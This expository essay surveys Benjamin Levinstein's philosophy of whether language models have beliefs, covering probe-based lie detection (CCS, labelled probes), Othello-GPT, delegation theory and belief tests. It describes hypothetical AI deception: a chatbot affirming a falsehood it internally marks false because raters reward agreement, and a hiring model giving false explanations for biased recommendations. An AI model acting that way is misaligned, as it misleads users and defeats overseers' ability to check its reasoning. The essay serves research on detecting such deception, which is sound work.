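# Benjamin Levinstein on whether language models have beliefs, and why it matters

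## The question and Levinstein's reasons for asking it

Benjamin Levinstein is a philosopher who works on knowledge, rational choice and artificial intelligence. Since 2023, mostly with the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Simon Goldstein, he has argued that nobody has yet shown that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot have beliefs, though nobody has shown that they do either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) call the question of whether LLMs have beliefs "largely an empirical matter". The answer depends on what happens inside the models, which researchers can investigate, but someone still has to say what would count as finding a belief there.

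Levinstein came to this question from formal epistemology, which uses probability theory to study what it is rational to believe. Levinstein's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2023) lists a doctorate from Rutgers in 2013, research posts at Bristol, Oxford and Rutgers, and a position at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 2017. Much of the earlier work concerns how to score degrees of belief for accuracy and when one person should defer to another's judgement, and Levinstein returns to both problems in the work on AI.

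A grant from the Mellon Foundation paid for Levinstein's change of subject. He planned to learn from computer scientists at Illinois and visit a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon (Winans, 2022, *Studying the decisions of artificial intelligence*). The grant proposal discussed COMPAS, a program that some US courtrooms use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. A 2016 report found that COMPAS systematically gave Black Americans higher risk ratings than similar white Americans. The program did not use race explicitly, but it used facts that correlate with race, such as whether an offender's parents had been to jail. Levinstein complained that people often have only "justified faith" in a computer's decision and cannot explain it.

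According to a March 2026 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, Levinstein had been on leave at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and would leave Illinois in the fall to continue there. A 2026 Daily Nous list, *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)*, also places him at the company. His affiliation matters because Anthropic has an interest in what people conclude about Claude's mind. The 2023 paper and the 2026 paper with Goldstein both list him at Illinois.

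### Predictions, activations and beliefs

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To produce a whole reply, a program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Training has two main phases. In the first, developers show the model the beginning of an existing passage, have it predict the next word, and adjust its settings slightly to make the real next word more probable. They repeat this with text from a large part of the internet. In the second, people or other AI models rate alternative answers to the same question, and developers push the model towards the kind of answer that gets high ratings. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) remark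 that the second phase makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear". In this simplified picture, neither phase rewards truth itself, and the second can reward a false answer if raters like it.

Between the input and the prediction, the model converts each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and revises the list through many layers of computation, mixing in information from earlier words. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Researchers with access to the model can read all of them, and can change one and see what happens to the output, but they can't tell directly what the numbers represent. To find out, they can train a probe, a small separate program that receives the activations without the text that produced them and learns to identify some property, such as whether the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to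 working out from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are considering.

In the journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) treat belief as a state that tracks truth and guides action. They concentrate on these two features and set aside other worries about LLMs, such as whether an LLM's words refer to anything. Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain thinks rain is more likely than not but isn't certain of it. To find beliefs in an LLM, one would look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and a computation that uses the tag to determine the output.

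Whether a chatbot's false answer is a lie or a mistake depends on the model's internal state. The data that Levinstein and Herrmann work with includes the false claim that the metal thallium is normally a liquid. Suppose a user who is convinced of this asks a chatbot to confirm it, and the chatbot does. If the model picked up bad information about thallium and its internal state marks the claim as true, the answer is a mistake. If its internal state marks the claim as false and it agrees anyway because raters have rewarded agreement, the answer is a lie, in the sense of a statement that the speaker believes to be false. More facts about thallium might correct the mistake but would not prevent the lie. The model may also have no internal marking of this kind, a possibility with no ordinary human counterpart, in which case neither word strictly applies.

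Economists have ways to find out what people actually believe. They can offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if the train is late, and see which bet the person takes. They can also pay for forecasts by a rule that gives people the highest expected payment when they report their real credence. Under the Brier score, a person who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. Someone whose real credence is 0.7 expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and only 70 cents from announcing certainty. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an LLM cannot collect the money, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

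Asking the model does not solve the problem. A model that produces falsehoods about thallium may also produce them about itself, and Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it answers such a question by examining its own activations, since it only has to give the kind of answer that its training favours. Careful wording does not help much, because anything included in the prompt or left out of it can shape the reply. In 2023 they also thought there was little behaviour to go on. If an investor keeps buying stocks, we can infer that she expects the market to rise, but a language model only produces text. This point is weaker now that models also operate software and carry out long tasks, but the difficulty with self-reports remains, which is why there is interest in looking inside the model.

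### Why the answer matters

The 2023 paper is mainly about lie detection. LLMs confidently state falsehoods, and people call this lying or hallucinating without carefully distinguishing the two. A tool that read a model's beliefs from its activations would tell them apart, and Levinstein and Herrmann think it would be useful to anyone from a student learning a new subject to a government gathering information for a decision. They also connect it to the Eliciting Latent Knowledge research programme, which looks for ways to make an AI system reveal what it knows when its ordinary answers may not.

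By 2024 the concern had widened to include false explanations as well as false statements. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that uses an LLM to interview job candidates, recommend whom to hire and explain why. The explanation might mention experience and communication skills when the recommendation was actually based on race or gender. The company cannot tell without some check on the model's internal process. Herrmann and Levinstein cite research showing that it is easy to write a plausible justification for a model's decision that has little to do with how the model reached it.

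The example is good, but handling it would take more than a lie detector. As COMPAS shows, a system can disadvantage a group through correlated facts without containing anything that resembles a belief about race. A tool that reads beliefs would expose an interviewer that knows its stated reasons are false, but it could miss one that sincerely gives the wrong reasons. To catch that, an auditor would have to trace what caused the recommendation.

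In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask about desires and intentions as well as beliefs, and their reasons for asking are broader too. People explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires. As people interact with LLMs more often, it matters whether such explanations are literally correct for LLMs or are "at best an elaborate metaphor".

Moral status is another reason for asking the question. On one important view, harming someone means frustrating their desires, so we may be able to wrong a system that has desires. Goldstein and Levinstein add that this may also require something else, such as consciousness. A working lie detector would do little to settle the question of moral status, because a system could keep track of what is true without wanting anything.

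Their remaining reason concerns AI safety. Many researchers worry that powerful AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with humanity's. Much of that discussion assumes that the systems will have goals and a view of the world that guides how they pursue them. If some obstacle prevents LLMs from having either, Goldstein and Levinstein say, that "may complicate our understanding" of what safety requires. They do not say that the obstacle would make the systems safe, and this would not follow, since COMPAS did damage without anyone supposing that it had goals.

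Herrmann and Levinstein write that measuring beliefs is "not sufficient on its own, or even necessary in general" for AI safety. A user can reasonably rely on a system without looking inside it if the system gives robust and reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. People can trust a weather service for much the same reason if its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein also support other researchers' efforts to build systems that do not deceive in the first place, or systems whose workings people can follow by design. They still argue for measuring beliefs because developers are quickly producing models that are neither honest nor interpretable by design, and somebody has to deal with the models that exist.

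### Deciding whether to trust a system

In a talk on 6 February 2026, Levinstein considered when people can do without measuring an AI system's beliefs. The abstract, on the University of Maryland's page *Ben Levinstein / Belief and trust in AI*, sets out two arguments. The first gives general conditions under which handing decisions to an AI system is rational and ethical even when we are uncertain about its internal states. The second proposes four criteria for recognising a belief-like representation and argues that current methods do not meet them. Cooney (2026) similarly found in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs. The talk was to end with ways of using AI responsibly while the question of its mental states remains unsettled.

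Levinstein and his coauthors work out the mathematics of delegation in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025). They start by observing that people constantly delegate to others whose interests differ from theirs, as when an investor pays an adviser whose fees she would rather avoid. Whether delegating is sensible depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the delegator's, and its reach, meaning the range of decisions open to it.

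Take accuracy first, and suppose that Alice is considering an AI agent that shares her values exactly. She totally trusts it if, for any quantity X and any threshold t, her own expectation follows the agent's:

E(X, given that the agent expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

In 2021, Levinstein, Kevin Dorst and three other colleagues proved that Alice should be willing to hand every possible decision to an agent if and only if she totally trusts it, a standard that few agents meet.

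Trusting the agent with a narrower range of decisions requires much less, and Alice can do it without sharing the agent's opinions. For example, say her credence in rain is 0.5, and she will be offered a bet on rain at a price she doesn't yet know. She considers the agent a very timid forecaster, and thinks that rain is certain when its credence is 0.6 and that there will be no rain when its credence is 0.4. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the agent choose, but she would not always agree with its choice. If a bet that pays a dollar is priced at 90 cents, an agent with a credence of 0.6 declines, while Alice would buy if she knew that credence.

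When values may differ as well, Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Alice would have to adopt the agent's preferences on learning what it believes and wants. For particular kinds of decision, considerable misalignment can be tolerable. In one example, a box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability. On her own, Alice would keep it shut, because opening it loses $12.50 on average. Bob knows one amount that is not in the box, but he values money differently from Alice, with utility that grows with the square root of the sum won or lost. If he decides, Alice gains about $23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues also charge her a fixed fee of $50 and still recommend delegating, which cannot be right in dollar terms because the fee is more than twice the gain. The example works with a fee of $10.

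Reach can matter even when Alice and Bob think exactly alike. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, with an average value of about 0.67 if she opens only those worth opening. Bob can also reach two better boxes, and his average is 1.9. Greater reach can also make things worse, since an AI system might have options such as sophisticated manipulation, or get into high-stakes automated negotiations that a person would never enter.

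All of this treats the agent as having credences and utilities. Herrmann and colleagues concede that real agents, particularly neural networks, are rarely ideally rational. They defend the assumption as a benchmark, on the grounds that if broad delegation is this hard to justify with an ideally rational agent, it will be no easier with an opaque one. But the two kinds of delegation depend on the assumption to different degrees. Total trust is a condition on what the agent expects, so it has no clear application to a system without beliefs. The paper's scoring method for limited delegation needs only the agent's choices, the likely decisions and what those choices would gain or lose. Someone could estimate these from a track record without making any claim about belief.

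Herrmann and colleagues sketch such a procedure, in which a person repeatedly chooses whether to delegate and learns from the results. They also note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A hospital can try out an AI system on appointment scheduling and stop if it does badly. A decision that can only be made once offers no earlier results to learn from, so a reliable way of finding out what the system believes would be most useful there.

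## Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

The best-known case against belief in language models comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, a passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote. A person who writes a sentence has something to communicate, a picture of the world and some idea of what the reader is thinking. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model has none of these, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. They call it a parrot because, in their view, it has only information about how words combine, and "stochastic" because chance plays a part in which words it produces.

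In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022) considers a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". The user takes this as a fact about the Moon landing, but the model has only supplied a likely continuation. It performs the same operation when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" or a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, although we distinguish history from fiction and both from a nursery rhyme. Shanahan concludes that knowing which word usually follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, anyone who could finish the rhyme would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

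Shanahan separates the bare model, which only returns probabilities for the next word, from the larger system that developers build around it. He compares the bare model to an encyclopedia, which contains the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda without believing it. He argues that to have beliefs about the world, a system must be able to revise them in light of evidence from the world. A person can do this by looking at a map or arguing with someone who disagrees, but a bare model can do neither. Shanahan infers that its internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but for the simple chatbots of 2022 his answer was no.

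Some readers took Shanahan to mean that no LLM could ever have beliefs. He had already denied this in 2022, and in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he explains that his subject is when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word applies most naturally to creatures that find things out by interacting with the world and then act differently. A text-only chatbot can't go and see whether a nearby pot is full of water. The word needs fewer caveats for a system that can take in images, fetch web pages or run programs, and fewer still for a robot with a camera. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he wrote with Beth Singler, also describes current models as "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

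By May 2026 Shanahan seems to have relaxed further. In a London talk, he said he was less resistant to speaking of belief for today's models and needed fewer qualifications than before, though the only available record is a garbled machine translation, ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026). This is what one would expect from the 2024 paper. His standard has stayed much the same, but chatbots have moved closer to it because they can now search the web and inspect images.

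### Goals and means

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that training a model to predict text doesn't rule out its having beliefs. Even if everything an LLM outputs is a prediction about words, keeping track of which claims are true could be a good way to make those predictions.

They compare the model with an investor who cares only about profit. Suppose she can leave $1,000 in the bank and earn $20, or use it to buy shares in a drug company that will gain $500 if regulators approve a new drug and lose $400 if they don't. If her credence in approval is p, she expects the shares to earn 500p − 400(1 − p) dollars, which beats the bank when p is above about 0.47. She doesn't care about medicine or about having true opinions on it, but she still needs a credence in approval, and she will tend to make more money if it is accurate. The fact that she is only maximising profit therefore doesn't show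 that she has no beliefs about the drug.

The same point holds more generally in decision theory. An ideal agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which it calculates from its credences and utilities. Its utilities cover everything it cares about, so its beliefs matter only because they help it choose well. Philosophers have made a similar point about evolution. Quine wrote that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

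Training rewards an LLM for good predictions, and knowing some physics helps in predicting the next line of a physics textbook. But a model learns from what people wrote, and where most writers repeat the same mistake, it does better by predicting the mistake than the truth. A model might predict best by tracking both what is true and what people say, or tracking what people say might be enough.

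Levinstein and Herrmann allow that training may not produce beliefs. In some situations there is little pressure for beliefs to be accurate, and biologists and philosophers have modelled cases where misjudging the payoffs of an interaction is an advantage. In others, selection favours having no beliefs. An animal whose food is almost always safe may do better to eat whatever it finds than to spend time and energy learning which items are dangerous. Showing that beliefs can be useful therefore doesn't establish that LLM training produces them, so they call the question largely empirical.

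They also left open one of the sceptics' worries in 2023, that a model might track something that helps it predict text and usually coincides with truth but isn't about the world at all. They suggested that researchers find out by identifying the hidden quantities a model uses for prediction. For example, someone predicting coin tosses might use an estimate of the coin's bias, which they never observe directly. Researchers would then check whether an LLM uses anything similar that amounts to a model of the world.

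### Whether models represent the world

To address this question, Goldstein and Levinstein collect the conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation and compare them with experiments on AI models. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the ones they trap. The researchers gave the model only lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without the rules or any picture of a board. It learned to give legal moves high probabilities, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

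One condition is that a representation must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square on the board was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

That result alone does not show that the model uses the information. A probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and learn to reconstruct the board by itself. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required a representation to have causal power, meaning it must help produce the system's behaviour. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations to correspond to a different board. After the edit, the model predicted different moves, including some that were illegal in the actual game.

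Fodor also required representations to affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when researchers left every game that began with one of them out of the training data, the model did equally well on those games. It could also predict moves for boards that no legal game could reach. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that Othello's rules work rather like a grammar, so this is limited evidence of reasoning about physical things. They also cite a study by Musker and Pavlick, who asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as a mop or a pencil. Like people, it gave more weight to an object's structure and how someone used it than to why someone had made it.

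On structural theories, relations among representations must mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that paired shades of red with numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then pair shades of blue with their codes, which suggests it had some grasp of how colours relate to one another.

Other theories explain representations by their origins. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. Training a language model similarly keeps the settings that reduce prediction errors. Unlike mutations, training adjustments aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this difference should matter.

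In 2024 Lin and colleagues reported that Othello-GPT gets from the board position to its next move by applying thousands of small rules rather than a few general principles. The model could still be tracking the board, so the finding leaves the evidence about information and causal power in place. It mainly weakens the claim that the model does anything like ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein add that their conditions can be met to different degrees. They think LLMs meet them to a higher degree than a robot vacuum cleaner, which may meet some of them a little.

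Othello-GPT is good evidence that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can develop an internal model of the situation the sequence describes. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, while internet text is full of contradictions and leaves much of the world undetermined. Shanahan could also accept that the model represents a board and still object that it cannot look at one.

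According to the sensory grounding objection, text alone cannot connect a model to the things it writes about. Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When one islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus cannot understand what a catapult is because it has never seen anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they deny that representation needs direct contact. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both. A model is connected to cats indirectly, because cats cause people to write about them and that writing shapes the model. A sufficiently clever octopus could also form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to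 see. In any case, many models now take in images as well as text.

Another objection is that LLMs memorise answers and fill the gaps with shortcuts. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a model learning modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. At first the model memorised the training examples, so it got them all right but did badly on new ones. After 10,000 rounds of training it had learned a general method that worked on new sums, and it then lost the memorised answers. Memorisation can therefore be a stage in training, although this has to be checked for each ability separately.

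### Why representation is not yet belief

A map represents a city, but nobody thinks a map has beliefs. Nearly every theory of belief also requires some connection to action, and philosophers disagree about how that connection works.

Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour, whatever its internal workings. Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. Carrying an umbrella is evidence that you expect rain only if you also want to stay dry. On this view, a model could represent Othello boards perfectly and still have no beliefs if its behaviour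 were too disorganised to reveal any goals.

Representationalists such as Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists can more easily investigate whether LLMs have beliefs. Behavioural evidence about LLMs is limited, but researchers have complete access to a model's activations, which they do not have to a person's brain. This access does not settle the question, since a representation that does not reliably guide behaviour would fail the representationalist test too.

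LLMs are also limited in how they can act, since on their own they only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that some models already control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT running GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. That might be strategic learning, or the model might have changed its behaviour because its prompt was different.

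Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to their case. Small changes in wording can make an LLM behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the LLM as pursuing a single goal. They credit the point to Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), who argue in *Role Play with Large Language Models* for treating chatbots as playing roles, so that people can describe them in everyday psychological words without attributing human characteristics they lack.

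One reply is that each session is a separate agent. If an LLM writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in another, the agent in the second wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. This is plausible when the task changes, but less so when rephrasing a question reverses the answer, because if every rewording created a new agent, no agent could be inconsistent.

Alternatively, a stable goal may explain the varying output. A model that wanted to please its users might tell them different things while its own beliefs stayed the same, and the variation would then be evidence of lying. But a model with no settled beliefs could produce the same variation.

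### Evidence from agents and decisions

Coding agents, which are LLMs with access to files and software tools, provide much more behaviour to study. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these agents break large jobs into parts, write code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a plan and follow it. An interpretationist can naturally say that the agent believes there is a bug in a certain file, wants to satisfy the user and intends to fix the bug next.

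Goldstein and Levinstein also give three reasons for doubt: the user sets an agent's goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training may produce only shallow habits that vary with the prompt. The first seems weak, since employees also take on goals that someone else sets. The third is the instability problem again, and long tasks are a good test of it because an agent that kept changing its goals would rarely finish one.

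The claim about memory is out of date as a general description. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and many coding agents save notes and read them at the start of the next session. In the talk ChainCatcher published, Shanahan described agents that run at intervals, check a user's email and carry out standing instructions. Such systems usually store text that software puts back into the prompt, while the model itself stays unchanged. For an interpretationist this could be enough, provided the agent keeps acting on what it has stored. A representationalist would have to decide whether the notes are part of the agent's mind or more like a diary it consults.

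In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, that LLMs can answer questions and make suggestions, and that these abilities involve having beliefs and desires. The argument doesn't require choosing a theory of representation first, but its weak point is its initial description of what LLMs do. Shanahan would happily say in conversation that ChatGPT answers questions, but he would deny that this settles whether the word "belief" applies without caveats.

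Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, replaced this dispute about descriptions with a test of whether one number, interpreted as a model's credence, could predict the model's answers to many different questions about the same case. Wilder explains in a blog post that predictability alone is not enough to show that a system has beliefs. Many systems without beliefs are predictable, and any behaviour looks rational if we attribute strange enough beliefs and desires to the system. The number therefore has to predict behaviour the way a belief would.

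Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three areas. Models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. The researchers gave the model 16 prompts for each case, three about how likely something was and 13 requiring a decision. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one, the model had to act if the probability was above a third. In another, it could take a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. If p is the probability of the event, the bet is worth taking when 2p − (1 − p) is above zero, which means p is above a third. Another version penalized missing a real case twice as heavily as a false alarm.

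They then estimated the credence z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For each yes-or-no decision they assumed that

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

They required β to be positive, so that a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. If the formula were flexible enough, a single number could encode any behaviour, and successful prediction would mean nothing.

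For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. The best models' behaviour remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two subject areas and applied it to the third. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the decision as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely. So instability under rewording is not a permanent feature of LLMs, at least for this kind of decision.

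The study also offers evidence on whether each session is a separate agent. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Even so, answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped predict decisions that followed another. The sessions behaved more like one person thinking a problem through several times, with somewhat different conclusions, than like separate agents.

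Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about questions with two possible answers, and they do not claim to have settled whether these models have beliefs in a philosopher's sense. For the best models, the probability they gave when asked captured over 90% of what the full set of answers could predict. This makes self-reports look more useful than Levinstein and Herrmann suggested in 2023, but a report can predict a model's decisions without being sincere. All 16 answers are the model's own outputs, so a model that consistently gave the same false estimate and acted on it would do as well on this test as an honest one.

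## Whether probes can read beliefs and catch lies

If a probe could read what a model takes to be true, it could expose a lie, because its reading would contradict the model's answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, also hoped that a probe could find the model's own view without depending on anyone else knowing the answer. People who rate a model's answers can't penalise errors they don't notice, so their ratings may become less reliable as the questions get harder.

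In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann tested two ways of building such a probe, one using sentences that people have labelled true or false and the other using no labels. They ran both on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model far weaker than current ones, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. For this part of the paper they assumed that the model had beliefs and asked whether the probes had found them.

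### Learning from labelled sentences

The labelled method comes from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected 6,084 simple statements on six subjects. About half were true, and the rest were false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They ran each statement through a language model and gave the probe the activations for the end of the sentence. The probe produced a number between 0 and 1, which training moved towards the correct label. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, so that a probe could not succeed by learning something specific to one subject.

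Levinstein and Herrmann added a seventh set of statements, trained probes on three of LLaMA's later layers and kept the best of ten attempts each time. The probes did well on ordinary sentences about subjects not covered in their training. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that had learned to detect truth should classify the negated sentences correctly too.

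| Test sentences | Ordinary | Negated | Negated, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored around 50%. The probes did worse than that on scientific facts. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, so the probes weren't only ignoring it, but whatever they had learned led to wrong answers more often than right ones. For the last column, the training data included the ordinary versions of the test sentences and negated sentences on the other subject. For instance, the probes for scientific facts had trained on 550 negated sentences about companies. They still did little better than guessing.

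Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that goes along with truth in simple sentences but not in others. They expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but they had a deeper worry about labels. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most claims about the minimum wage. Nearly all the true sentences that remain are also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say in public. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would therefore score as well as one that detected "true".

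They compare this to an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel. Researchers can add photos of cows on beaches to the classifier's training data, and they can add some unpopular truths to a probe's. But they can't add correct labels for questions that nobody can answer, which is where a probe would be most useful. Wrong labels make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's data labeled as true the claim that humans have exactly five senses, and a probe would match that label better by tracking common opinion than by tracking the truth.

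Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the negation failure to the model, not the probe. Using eight Llama models, they trained simple probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model.

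This is a good reason not to assume that the 2023 numbers hold for probes in general. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar for a lie detector. Their result also doesn't weaken the argument about labels, because a probe that detected "true and commonly believed" could still handle negation well.

### Learning from consistency

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), avoids labels altogether. Researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version must be true and the other false. The probe sees the activations for each version and gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training then reduces the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

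consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, which the confidence loss is meant to prevent. Neither loss depends on whether the probe's outputs are correct.

The confidence loss also means that the probe's numbers can't be the model's credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. A probe that reported this accurately would give 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, with a consistency loss of zero and a confidence loss of 0.4², or 0.16. If it gave 0.99 and 0.01, the consistency loss would still be zero, but the confidence loss would be only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme answers whatever the model's credence is. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that, at best, the probe could show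 which claims a model accepts, but not how confident the model is in them.

Burns and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.2% for their probes, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. They also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%, which is roughly how a lie detector should perform. The probe was less accurate, at about 62%, on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as LLaMA.

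On LLaMA, Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes reached a total loss of 0.003 to 0.013, close to zero, but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. Since the loss doesn't settle which end of the scale means "true", researchers score these probes by whichever reading does better, so 50% is the lowest possible result. Most of the probes had learned to detect negation. In two of the three layers, they gave sentences without "not" an average probability of at least 0.97 and sentences with it less than 0.04. Such outputs are consistent and confident, but they don't indicate which sentences are true. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activations for each type of sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't work on their data.

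They accept that a cleverer adjustment might. Their more general objection is that many properties other than truth are just as consistent. Let x be a claim and let P mean that most people believe x. If "x is true and commonly believed" is false, then either x is false or most people don't believe it. One of the two must hold, so

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

For example, say there is a probability of 0.6 that x is true and commonly believed, 0.1 that it is true but not commonly believed, 0.1 that it is false but commonly believed, and 0.2 that it is neither. The probabilities of x and not-x are then 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. The probability of "x and P" is 0.6 and the probability of "not-x or not-P" is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4, which also add up to 1. A consistency test can't distinguish a probe that gives the first pair of numbers from one that gives the second.

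The example is a little contrived, because the probe has to track different properties in the two sentences. If it tracked "true and commonly believed" in both, it might assign them 0.6 and 0.2, for a consistency loss of 0.04. So the consistency loss does penalize some alternatives to truth. But it doesn't penalize "most people believe it", provided that most people have an opinion one way or the other, and this is the alternative one would most expect to find in a system trained on human writing.

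Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a stronger result. A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and still have zero for both losses. The probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent, so the two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to texts that asked whether a film review was positive. CCS probes then did no better than chance on the reviews, and many sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. When the text gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than what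 the review said. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a model's beliefs, since a model of human text has to keep track of what many different people think.

### What the failures leave open

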